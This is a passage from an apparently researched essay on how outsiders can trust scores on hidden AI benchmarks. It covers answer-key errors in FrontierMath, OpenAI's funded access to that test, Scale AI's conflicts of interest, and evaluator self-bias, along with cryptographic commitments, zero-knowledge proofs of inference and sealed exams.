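(1 − *d* × *e*)ⁿ.

Weak reviewers make a bad test look good:

| Share of faults that reviewers recognize | Chance that five items reveal a fault, if 42% are faulty | Highest error rate consistent with 30 apparently clean items |
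|---|---|---|
| All | 93% | 10% |
| Half | 69% | 19% |
| One in six | 30% | 57% |

The last row assumes reviewers recognize one in six errors because, at that rate, they would have judged a 42% error rate to be 7%, Epoch's original estimate. A larger sample helps a little, but reviewers will miss errors that none of them can recognize even if they read the whole test.

Reviewers do better if they solve each problem before looking at the official answer, as the second solvers did for GSM1k. In the Omni-MATH audit, the flaws in the three badly posed problems became clear only when somebody tried to solve them. Solving every problem takes a lot of time, however. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take days. At one working day each, 30 problems would take six weeks of expert work, split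 among people from many specialties.

AI review is much cheaper, and FrontierMath suggests that it can find faults that years of expert vetting and testing missed. But models can also overlook faults. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark that includes 99 problems its makers kept because they were flawed. Some lack a necessary assumption and others contradict themselves. A model gets a mark only if it identifies the flaw. The best model tested, GLM-5, scored just under 50%, while models in the Qwen3 family scored under 3%. More computing time made models better at solving sound problems but did not help them as much with spotting flawed ones.

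Newer models may do better, and a model given the official solution and told to look for mistakes has an easier task than one trying to solve the problem. An owner can measure how well reviewers, human or model, find errors by planting known ones in a copy of the test and counting how many they catch. This gives an estimate of *d*, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

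### Using models' results to find suspect items

An owner can also search the results of past runs for items that behave oddly. The discrimination score, which exposed suspicious questions in MMLU, is the correlation between passing one item and doing well on the whole test. One common formula is

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average test scores of the models that pass and fail the item, *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores, and *p* is the share of models that pass.

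Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, so *s* is 14.1. If the best three pass an item and the other two fail, the passing models average 70 (*M*₁), the failing models average 45 (*M*₀), and *r* is 25 / 14.1 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.87. If only the weakest two pass, *r* is −0.87, and the official answer may be a common mistake that strong models avoid.

Five models are too few to establish whether an item is faulty. If two of the five pass an item by luck, there is a one in ten chance that they are the weakest two, so a long test will produce many false alarms. When every model fails an item, the passing group is empty, and the score is useless for telling an impossible problem from a very hard one.

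Across well over 100 runs that Epoch AI had collected by October 2025, various models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Allowing for a 10% error rate, Epoch concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Eight months later, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 turned out to be faulty, the same share that no model had solved by October 2025. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones may not be the same, but the unsolved ones would have been a good place to start looking for errors.

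When models fail an item, their wrong answers can be more informative than the failure itself. A FrontierMath answer is typically a large integer or a complicated expression, so two models are very unlikely to guess the same one. When several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the official one, as happened with the misstated public problem, an expert should check the item. The agreement doesn't prove the official answer wrong, because models can share a mistake, and those from different developers may well have similar blind spots. Epoch found that 140 of the 165 solved problems had been solved in at least two of its six groups of runs, and took this as a sign that different developers' models have similar skills.

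An outsider could run these checks without reading the test. Rajore and colleagues propose an audit function, a program that runs on the hidden items and reveals only its result to the auditor. It could count the items that have a negative discrimination score, or those where the strongest models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The auditor could then ask to see only those items and a random sample. The sample is necessary because the checks will miss a wrong answer in the key if models tend to give the same answer. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss problems with a benchmark.

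### Retired items and machine-checked answers

Once an owner retires an item, publishing it lets anyone look for errors without risk to the score. If the owner picks the retired items at random, the error rate among them is a fair estimate for the items still in use. The estimate is misleading if the owner retires the cleanest items or repairs them just before publication. Publication comes too late for decisions already based on the old scores, so it works best alongside a confidential review at the start.

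A mathematics benchmark can also work without an answer key if a computer checks the proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a later benchmark of 68 problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The problem statements can still be wrong. Fifty came from an existing Google project. Epoch had AI write the other 18 and reviewed them itself, but it warns that it is not expert in Lean and that errors may remain. In virology or chemistry, no program can check answers this way, so a benchmark's owner has to rely on experts who can tell when the key is wrong.

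## Who pays for, owns and has seen the hidden tasks?

Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath secret from the public but not from OpenAI, which had paid for the problems and owned them. When OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024, readers did not know that it already had access to many of the questions and answers. Such access weakens two of the seven claims: that the developer had not seen the items, and that nobody left out unfavourable runs.

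### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems from Epoch AI, which had approached several possible funders. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to their statements and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

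Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in one sentence of an updated paper, which did not mention ownership or access.

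More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and had agreed to keep them confidential. In January, an Epoch AI contractor complained online that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

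Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material even indirectly, for instance by generating variations of it. OpenAI had not answered a question about training when Meyer published the article.

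A developer that owns a test has a large advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on it. With the questions and answers, it can test every experimental version of a model, keep the training methods that raise the score and publish only the best result. McAleese's statement, if true, rules this out for o3, but outsiders cannot check it. Other companies had no copy of the problems, so they could not have used them this way.

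### What the FrontierMath holdout can reveal

Besiroglu described the holdout set as a safeguard that let Epoch verify OpenAI's results. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing the set. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but, The Decoder reported, could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on the holdout set. The January clarification confirmed that Epoch was still finishing the set's 50 problems, so there was no holdout set to test o3 on in December.

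OpenAI would own these 50 problems too, and would receive the statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper test needed problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding the answers makes cheating more expensive, as with M-GATE. But OpenAI could afford to hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems, or could train a model more heavily on the branches of mathematics they cover.

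In April 2025, OpenAI's released version of o3 scored about 10% in Epoch's test. *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on the result, quotes several possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's own. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The gap is therefore a reason to ask about test conditions, but not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

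When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, it reported that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20, although it has to send them to OpenAI's computers whenever it tests an OpenAI model.

Epoch AI has compared OpenAI models' scores on the two parts several times. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5 Pro, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro.

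| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems Epoch AI had held out, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results.

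This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is a good test only if the held-out problems are as hard as the rest. If they were, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The held-out problems may therefore be easier, which could hide some inflation of scores on the rest. Epoch had also not yet corrected the faulty problems, which may have been unevenly divided between the two parts. Epoch could measure the difference in difficulty by comparing the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models on the two parts, because OpenAI's access gives those models no advantage on either.

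On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions were held out. Epoch notes that the difference is not statistically significant. With so few held-out problems, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the result is consistent with no score inflation or a lot of it. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so the comparison would not show any advantage from the statements alone.

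### What Epoch has changed

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by letting any company pay to use them. It also promised to tell every contributor where the funding came from and to name the funders when it released a benchmark.

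Epoch AI has since been more open about payments. It disclosed that xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. It also said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results, however the model performs. No one has exclusive access to FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, because Epoch AI published the problems and the code for running the test.

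OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI discloses this in its current notice for the corrected version, which describes OpenAI's part as "a subset" and refers readers to a fuller conflict of interest statement. The exact counts published with GPT-5.4's results are more useful than the word "subset", because the size of the holdout determines how small a score inflation it can detect. Those counts predate the June 2026 correction, so readers would also need to know whether OpenAI received the corrected answers.

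### A company that sells training data and ranks its customers

Scale AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data to some of the developers whose models it ranks on its SEAL leaderboards. Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini write in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI and Cohere were Scale's customers while Scale was evaluating their models.

A company in this position has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers' models, but it could also favour them by accident. The prompts it sells for training may resemble those in its tests, and the people who write its training answers may also judge the models. Bansal and Maini did not see this kind of bias in the SEAL rankings at the time. They recommend that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties, and suggest separating the two businesses, as financial firms separate divisions whose interests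 conflict.

Scale AI's main safeguard is against developers who might record the test. By default, Scale lists a model only if its developer has never had a model tested on the same prompts, so a company's next model normally needs new prompts. Scale can make an exception for a major launch when it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, but it greys out the model's entry and notes the risk. The rule does not restrict what Scale itself sells.

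Scale AI made a more relevant promise for SEAL Showdown, a newer leaderboard based on users' preferences. It promised not to sell or share data from the past 60 days that comes from the same distribution, or general mix of prompts, as the live leaderboard. That appears to leave it free to sell older data. The 60-day delay may remove only part of the advantage of training on such data, because users' requests probably don't change much in two months. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts.

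Scale's other products give it a further stake in the results. The encyclopedia article *Scale AI* describes Scale Evaluation, launched in April 2025, which tests a model for weaknesses and flags where more training data would help. Scale can therefore find a model's weakness, sell the data to fix it and rank the improved model.

In June 2025 Meta, which competes with the other developers on the leaderboards, agreed to buy 49% of Scale for a reported $14.8 billion. The shares are non-voting and Scale remains a separate company, but its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a senior position at Meta. OpenAI then began to phase out its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Scale therefore had more reason to favour Meta and less to favour OpenAI.

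Scale has continued to rank models. In December 2025 it used its leaderboards to choose the winners of its first annual awards, announced in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025). In March 2026 it moved its evaluation research into a larger division called Scale Labs. The top five models in a 2026 Showdown ranking published by Scale Labs all came from Anthropic or OpenAI. That ranking shows no obvious favouritism towards Meta, but a ranking alone can't rule out a smaller bias that moves a model up a few places.

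Under Scale's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, developers can have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. Developers could therefore report results selectively.

### A simulation of an honest evaluator's bias

Bansal and Maini also tested whether an evaluator acting in good faith might favour models trained on its own data. They simulated two companies that each sold training answers and judged models. GPT-4o played the staff of one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of the other. They chose these two models because their Chatbot Arena ratings were almost the same.

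GPT-4o and Claude each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a small open Mistral model, one on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and the other on Claude's (model B). Both copies responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better response to every query. The published counts cover 803 of the queries.

| Evaluator | Preferred model A | Preferred model B | Rating of A | Rating of B |
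|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

GPT-4o rated model A 7 Elo points above model B, while Claude rated model B 81 points above model A. An 81-point lead means that the higher-rated model should win about 61% of comparisons. Each model was rated 44 points higher by the evaluator that had supplied its training data than by the other evaluator. Bansal and Maini note that developers publicly boast about leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

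With about 800 queries, this disagreement is too large to be due to chance. It is harder to tell which evaluator was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude:

(407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 12.9%

(489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 10.5%.

Both numerators are 93, because GPT-4o chose model A 93 more times than Claude did and therefore chose model B 93 fewer times. The two percentages come from the same disagreement, so they don't show that both evaluators were biased. Nearly all the bias was Claude's if the fine-tuned models were equally good, but it was GPT-4o's if model B deserved to win 61% of the time. The researchers would have needed a neutral judge, such as a varied panel of people, to tell these cases apart.

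The experiment also can't show how biased a real company would be, because language models stood in for human annotators. One language model wrote all the training answers for each side and later judged the results, and other research has found that such models recognize and favour their own writing. A real company employs many annotators, whose tastes may partly cancel out, but if they all follow the same style guide, they may share a strong preference for that style.

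The simulation is still useful because the ratings depended on who was judging even though it excluded deliberate cheating and leaked test questions. This is a reason to be most cautious about leaderboards that depend on somebody's preferences. On a mathematics test with a fixed answer key, an annotator's taste can't affect the marking, though a company might still sell training problems very similar to those in the test.

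### How SecureBio limits what developers can learn

SecureBio also runs private evaluations for developers, but it gives them much less information than Epoch gave OpenAI. Developers may see some of the tasks but not the solutions or scoring information. They receive only summary scores, so they cannot find out which tasks their models failed and work on those. SecureBio keeps its holdout sets entirely private, whereas OpenAI has the statements of FrontierMath's held-out problems in Tiers 1–3.

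SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations and checks whether tasks have leaked publicly. It also marks the evaluations with canary strings, which are unique strings that would not occur in ordinary text. If one turns up on a public website, the file that contained it has probably leaked. Developers can also search for the string to keep leaked files out of their training data. But a search will miss copies from which somebody has removed the string and tasks that a developer has reworded.

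Under SecureBio's rules, developers may check a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also discloses whether the developer paid for the work. These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its practices, but they are specific enough for a reader to notice if a later report does not follow them.

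### What the owner of a hidden test should disclose

Readers need five facts about a hidden test before they can judge how far its owner, funder or customers might have influenced a score:

1. **The funder.** The owner should name everyone who paid for the test, and disclose whether they develop, invest in or sell data for any of the models on it.
2. **The owner of the items.** This may not be the organization whose name is on the test. Whoever owns the items may be able to keep competitors from using them.
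3. **Everyone with access.** The owner should list who has seen the questions, who has seen the answers, how many of each they saw and when. The list should include companies that received questions while their models were being tested.
4. **The written limits on use.** A ban on training is not enough. The terms should also cover using the test to choose between versions of a model, and writing similar tasks for training.
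5. **Who may block publication.** This covers the results and the other four facts, since Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

An owner can give all this information without revealing a single task. An invented disclosure might read:

> Company X paid for this test and owns its 300 questions. Its staff have had 250 of them, with answers, since March. We have shared the other 50 only by sending them to each model we test, under terms that forbid the model's developer from keeping them. Company X's contract forbids it from using the questions for training or for choosing between model versions. It may ask us to remove trade secrets from our report, but it cannot delay or block publication. We do not sell training data.

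A reader could then treat Company X's score on the 250 questions with caution and look first at its score on the other 50. If Company X's model did much better on the 250 than on the 50, and its competitors' models did not, the most likely explanation would be Company X's access to the 250.

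## How can a hidden test be shown to have been fixed in advance?

The owner of a hidden test could name everyone who has seen it and still change the items after the run, for instance by dropping questions on which a favoured model did badly. The first of the seven claims, that the owner fixed the items beforehand, is the easiest to prove without making the test public. Before the run, the owner publishes a short code computed from the test. Anyone who later sees the test can check that it gives the same code.

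### Hashes and commitments

The code comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a string of fixed length, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash has 64 characters whether the file contains one word or a thousand questions. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a hard-to-guess file from its hash.

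Short answers are easy to guess, however. If an owner published the hash of a multiple-choice answer, an outsider could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched. The owner can prevent this by making a commitment:

1. Generate a long random value, such as the results of 256 coin flips, and keep it secret.
2. Join the random value to the answer and hash the two together.
3. Publish the hash.
4. Later, open the commitment by revealing the answer and the random value, so that anyone can hash them and compare the result.

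An outsider testing the guess "C" would also have to guess the random value, which has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possibilities. The owner can't switch to "D" later, because they would have to find another random value that gives the same hash when joined to "D".

An owner can still cheat by committing to several versions of a test, running a model on all of them and then pointing to the version that gave the best score. Readers therefore need a public record, outside the owner's control, that shows one code for each named test and the date the code appeared.

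### One code for 300 items

If the owner hashes the whole test as a single file, nobody can check one item without seeing all of them. A hash tree solves this problem.

Suppose a test has 300 items. The owner commits to each item separately, using a new random value each time, which produces 300 codes. The owner then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 150 codes. Repeating this leaves 75, then 38, and so on until one code remains, called the root. If a level has an odd number of codes, the leftover code moves up unpaired. The owner publishes only the root.

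To reveal item 117, the owner hands over the item, its random value and the nine codes needed to recompute the root of the tree. The checker hashes the item with its random value, joins the result to the first code and hashes again, then repeats this step with each remaining code. If the final result matches the root, item 117 was in the test when the owner published the root. The nine codes total 288 bytes and disclose nothing about the other 299 items. A test with a million items would need about 20 codes.

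Owners sometimes have good reasons to change a test, as Epoch AI did when it corrected FrontierMath. The owner can then publish a second root and state which root each score belongs to. If the unchanged items keep their random values, an auditor can compare the old and new lists of item codes to see which items changed, without reading any of them.

### From a commitment to a checked score

A full check of a score on the 300-item test could work like this:

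1. The owner commits to the items and answers, and to the scoring code, prompts and settings. The owner also announces how a later draw will choose items for inspection.
2. The evaluator runs the model, publishes the score, and commits to all 300 replies and marks.
3. A random number that neither party controls, such as the result of a national lottery on a date named in step 1, selects 30 items.
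4. The owner and evaluator open those 30 items, replies and marks to an auditor, who checks them against the commitments and reruns the scoring code. The evaluator also opens all 300 marks to the public, so that anyone can add them up.

The owner has to commit before the draw, as in *TRUCE*. The evaluator must do so too, because they could otherwise correct the 30 drawn marks afterwards. If the evaluator had falsely marked 30 replies as correct, raising the score by 10 percentage points, the draw would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. With six false marks, worth 2 points, the chance falls to 47%, so the auditor would need to inspect more items to catch small frauds.

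| | Claim | What the protocol contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner fixed the items before the run. | Strong support |
| 2 | The items measure what the test's name says. | Only what the auditor learns from reading 30 items |
| 3 | The answers are right. | Only what the auditor learns from checking 30 answers |
| 4 | The developer had not seen the items or trained on them. | Nothing |
| 5 | The evaluator ran the stated model under the stated conditions. | A fixed record of the planned conditions, but no proof that the evaluator followed them |
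| 6 | Nobody left out unfavourable runs. | Nothing, since the evaluator could commit to the best of several runs |
| 7 | The evaluator computed the score correctly. | Good support, subject to the size of the sample |

A commitment doesn't show who has seen the problems or whether they are correct. If Epoch AI had published a Merkle root for FrontierMath in November 2024, every problem could have matched it even though OpenAI had access and some problems were faulty.

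### Public questions with hashed answers

Owners can also publish the questions and hide only the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes this for subjects such as bioterrorism, where an ordinary answer key would list dangerous facts.

Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An organizer sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts answer those they can and hash these answers too. The organizer keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match, then publishes the questions with the hashes. The organizer never sees a readable answer, but the agreement gives some assurance that the answers are right. Developers can ask a model the questions, hash its replies and count how many match the published hashes.

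Each question must have a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a reply that differs by even one character gives a different hash. This rules out questions about why an experiment failed, though such questions may be a better test of a model's practical usefulness.

Guessing is a more serious problem. An ordinary commitment protects a short answer with a secret random value, but a hashmark can't use one, because anyone who knows the answer must be able to check it. Bricman instead joins each answer to its question before hashing. This prevents an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes on every question, but the attacker can still guess the answer to any single question, which would take at most two tries if the question is yes-or-no.

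Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer. If the answer is one of 10,000 chemical names, trying them all would take about a week on one core, or under two hours on 100 cores. An attacker could also ask a language model for its 100 most likely answers and test them all in under two hours on one core. A model that gets a question wrong on its first attempt may well include the right answer among those 100, so this protection weakens as models improve.

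Bricman acknowledges that the published questions could draw attention to dangerous topics. Adding harmless decoy questions would reduce this risk but make scores harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90% without answering any of the dangerous ones. A developer could also lie by reporting a higher or lower score than its model achieved. The method is therefore most useful to developers who want to know what their own models can do, and gives outsiders little evidence that a reported score is true.

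### Committing to a judge's score

Many tests use one AI model to judge another's answers, and the judge may be biased if it knows which model wrote them. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose making the judge commit to its score before it learns which model it is judging. The judge reads an anonymous answer, chooses a score, and publishes a hash of the score joined to a secret random value. After the model's name is revealed, the judge reveals the score and the random value, and a program on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, checks them against the hash.

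Pardasani and Singh ran a pilot study to find out whether models score an answer differently when they see the name of the model that wrote it. Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half political or about preferences. Seven models then scored the answers both with and without the author's name. No model judged its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and author.

The two halves of the test gave 36 comparisons in total, and three were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two. The strongest result was that Llama 3.3 70B gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B higher marks on the subjective questions when it was shown the name (*p* = 0.0042). Even this would not pass a standard correction for 36 comparisons, which requires *p* below 0.05 / 36 = 0.0014. Pardasani and Singh found larger differences on smaller groups of questions, but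 testing more groups also produces more false positives. They accept that the marginal results need replication on a larger scale.

The pilot is weak evidence of bias, but blind judging is easy enough to be worth doing anyway. The protocol can't prove that the judging was blind, because an operator could privately tell the judge the author's name before it commits. Pardasani and Singh also note that a judge might recognize another model's writing style.

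The blockchain adds little beyond a record of when each hash appeared, because the hash already prevents the judge from changing its score. That record could help if many parties distrust one another and can't agree on who should keep it. Otherwise, a test's owner could get much the same benefit by sending the hash to several competing developers and a public archive. Pardasani and Singh ran their demonstration on Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain on one computer, so no independent party kept the record.

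### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model earned a particular score, which a commitment can't. The proof is a file that convinces a checker that somebody performed a stated computation correctly on committed data, without revealing the data. The prover rewrites the computation as a very long list of simple equations and commits to the values in them. Hashing those commitments produces random challenges that test the equations in combination. A prover who cheated on even one equation would almost certainly fail, so the checker doesn't need to repeat the whole computation.

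*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to apply this to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and proves that a model with this hash produced each answer. A further proof can show that the answers were marked correctly while revealing only the final percentage. If the test's owner also publishes a hash of the test, the public can learn that a fixed model scored, for example, 60% on a fixed test without seeing the weights or the test.

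Customers could later ask for proof that an ordinary reply came from a model with the same hash, which would show whether the company was still serving the model it had tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

Such proofs support the claims that the items were fixed, that the stated model was used and that the scoring was correct. They don't help with contamination, because a model that had memorized the answers would still pass. A developer could also prove its best run and omit the others. South and colleagues accept that a proved score is only as useful as the test used.

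The main obstacle has been the time needed to compute the proofs. South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and a proof for one token of output took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, the proofs for a 300-question multiple-choice test with one token per answer would take nearly ten days if run one after another.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, is much faster than an earlier system called VerInf. Its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and appears to be the largest model anyone has used with this kind of proof. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor. That takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. The proof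 for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer processor can check it in about 20 seconds. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve takes 223 seconds for a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, the 300-question test would take about 48 minutes on one processor, for a model with more than a million times as many parameters as the 2024 model.

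FlashProve is still unsuitable for many current tests. It can handle at most 1,024 tokens at a time, whereas Anthropic allowed its models a million tokens per attempt on the Dyno RNA test. By default, each proof covers only one generated token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for an essay.

The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies researchers examined matched that version's top-ranked token at every position. The proofs would cover what customers use only if the company served them the whole-number version.

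Solberg's own system, Sable, can prove whole replies, including random word choices, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32.5 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. The whole-number version of that model scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, so a company's proven score may differ slightly from the ordinary model's. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to extend proofs that keep weights secret to models as companies normally run them, but the fullest results so far are for small models.

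A faster method is to build a hash tree from the intermediate values in a model's computation and open a few of them for inspection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to these values for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. The guarantee is weaker because the checker inspects only part of the computation.

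None of these methods keeps the questions from the developer, because whoever makes the proof needs both the questions and the model's weights. Keeping the questions secret from the developer too would require secure hardware or multi-party computation, in which the parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

### Sealed exams and temporary secrecy

It matters much less whether a developer sees the questions if nobody will use them again. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam modelled on the international school olympiads, where the problems stay secret only until the contest ends.

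Organizers would invite people to contribute problems without announcing what kinds would appear. A committee would choose the problems, seal them in an encrypted archive and publish its hash. Developers would know the rules, such as time limits and scoring policy, but would have to submit a finished model before seeing any problems. The organizers would run every model with the same software and publish the results. Two to four weeks later they would release the problems and scoring code, and anyone could check the archive against the hash.

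This would support more of the seven claims than a commitment alone would. Developers could not train on problems they had not seen, although similar ones might already be in their training data. If the organizers enforced a limit of one entry per developer, developers also could not try many versions on the exam and report the best. Once the organizers released the problems, outsiders could check the answers, the marking and what the exam measured.

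The protection is weaker for models that run only on a company's own computers. The company would promise not to change its model during the exam, and the organizers could repeat some questions to look for changes, but they could not detect every hidden substitution. Cruz and Aji would therefore list these results separately from those for models the organizers run themselves.

Nobody has yet held such an exam. Cruz and Aji suggest starting with five to ten kinds of task and 1,000 to 5,000 questions in total. With so few kinds, the ranking could depend heavily on which ones the committee chose. If the organizers found a scoring error during the exam, they would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

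Temporary secrecy takes more work because the organizers need new problems for every exam. Scores from different years can't be compared unless somebody adjusts for differences in difficulty between the exams. The owner of a permanently private set can reuse the same items for years, but more companies receive them each year, and errors can go uncorrected for a long time, as in FrontierMath. Outsiders could start looking for errors in a sealed exam within weeks of the results.

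Temporary secrecy therefore seems better for mathematics, programming and general knowledge tests whose scores are meant to settle an important question. An owner who also wants to track progress could keep a few items from each exam secret and reuse them in the next, though companies tested through an API would already have received those items.

Permanent secrecy is still necessary when publishing the items would be dangerous, as with detailed questions about making a pathogen more harmful. A hash tree is especially useful here because the owner can show individual items to an inspector with the right clearance, who can use the published root to confirm that they belong to the test that produced the score.

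## Can a secret test be run on a secret model?

A developer can prove its model's score without revealing the weights, but it has to read the questions. An evaluator could keep the questions secret by running the test on its own computers, but it would then need a copy of the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

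### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*₁ be what the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*₁ what it requires from the evaluator. Let *P*₂ and *R*₂ be the same for the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if one side requires something the other wants to keep, and the problem is mutual if this is true in both directions:

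*P*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ≠ ∅ and *P*₂ ∩ *R*₁ ≠ ∅.

Evaluators may need information and access that developers want to withhold. They may need to know exactly which version they are testing, to test a version without safeguards, or to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities make results more precise for the same number of runs, but outsiders can also use them to work out parts of the model's design.

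Developers have less reason to see the evaluator's secrets. They don't need to read the questions, but they want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The obvious way to get it is to watch what the evaluator sends, which exposes the questions. Most of the conflict would disappear if developers could get that assurance another way.

An evaluator may also want to hide its methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer controls the model and usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect one.

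### Whom the parties have to trust

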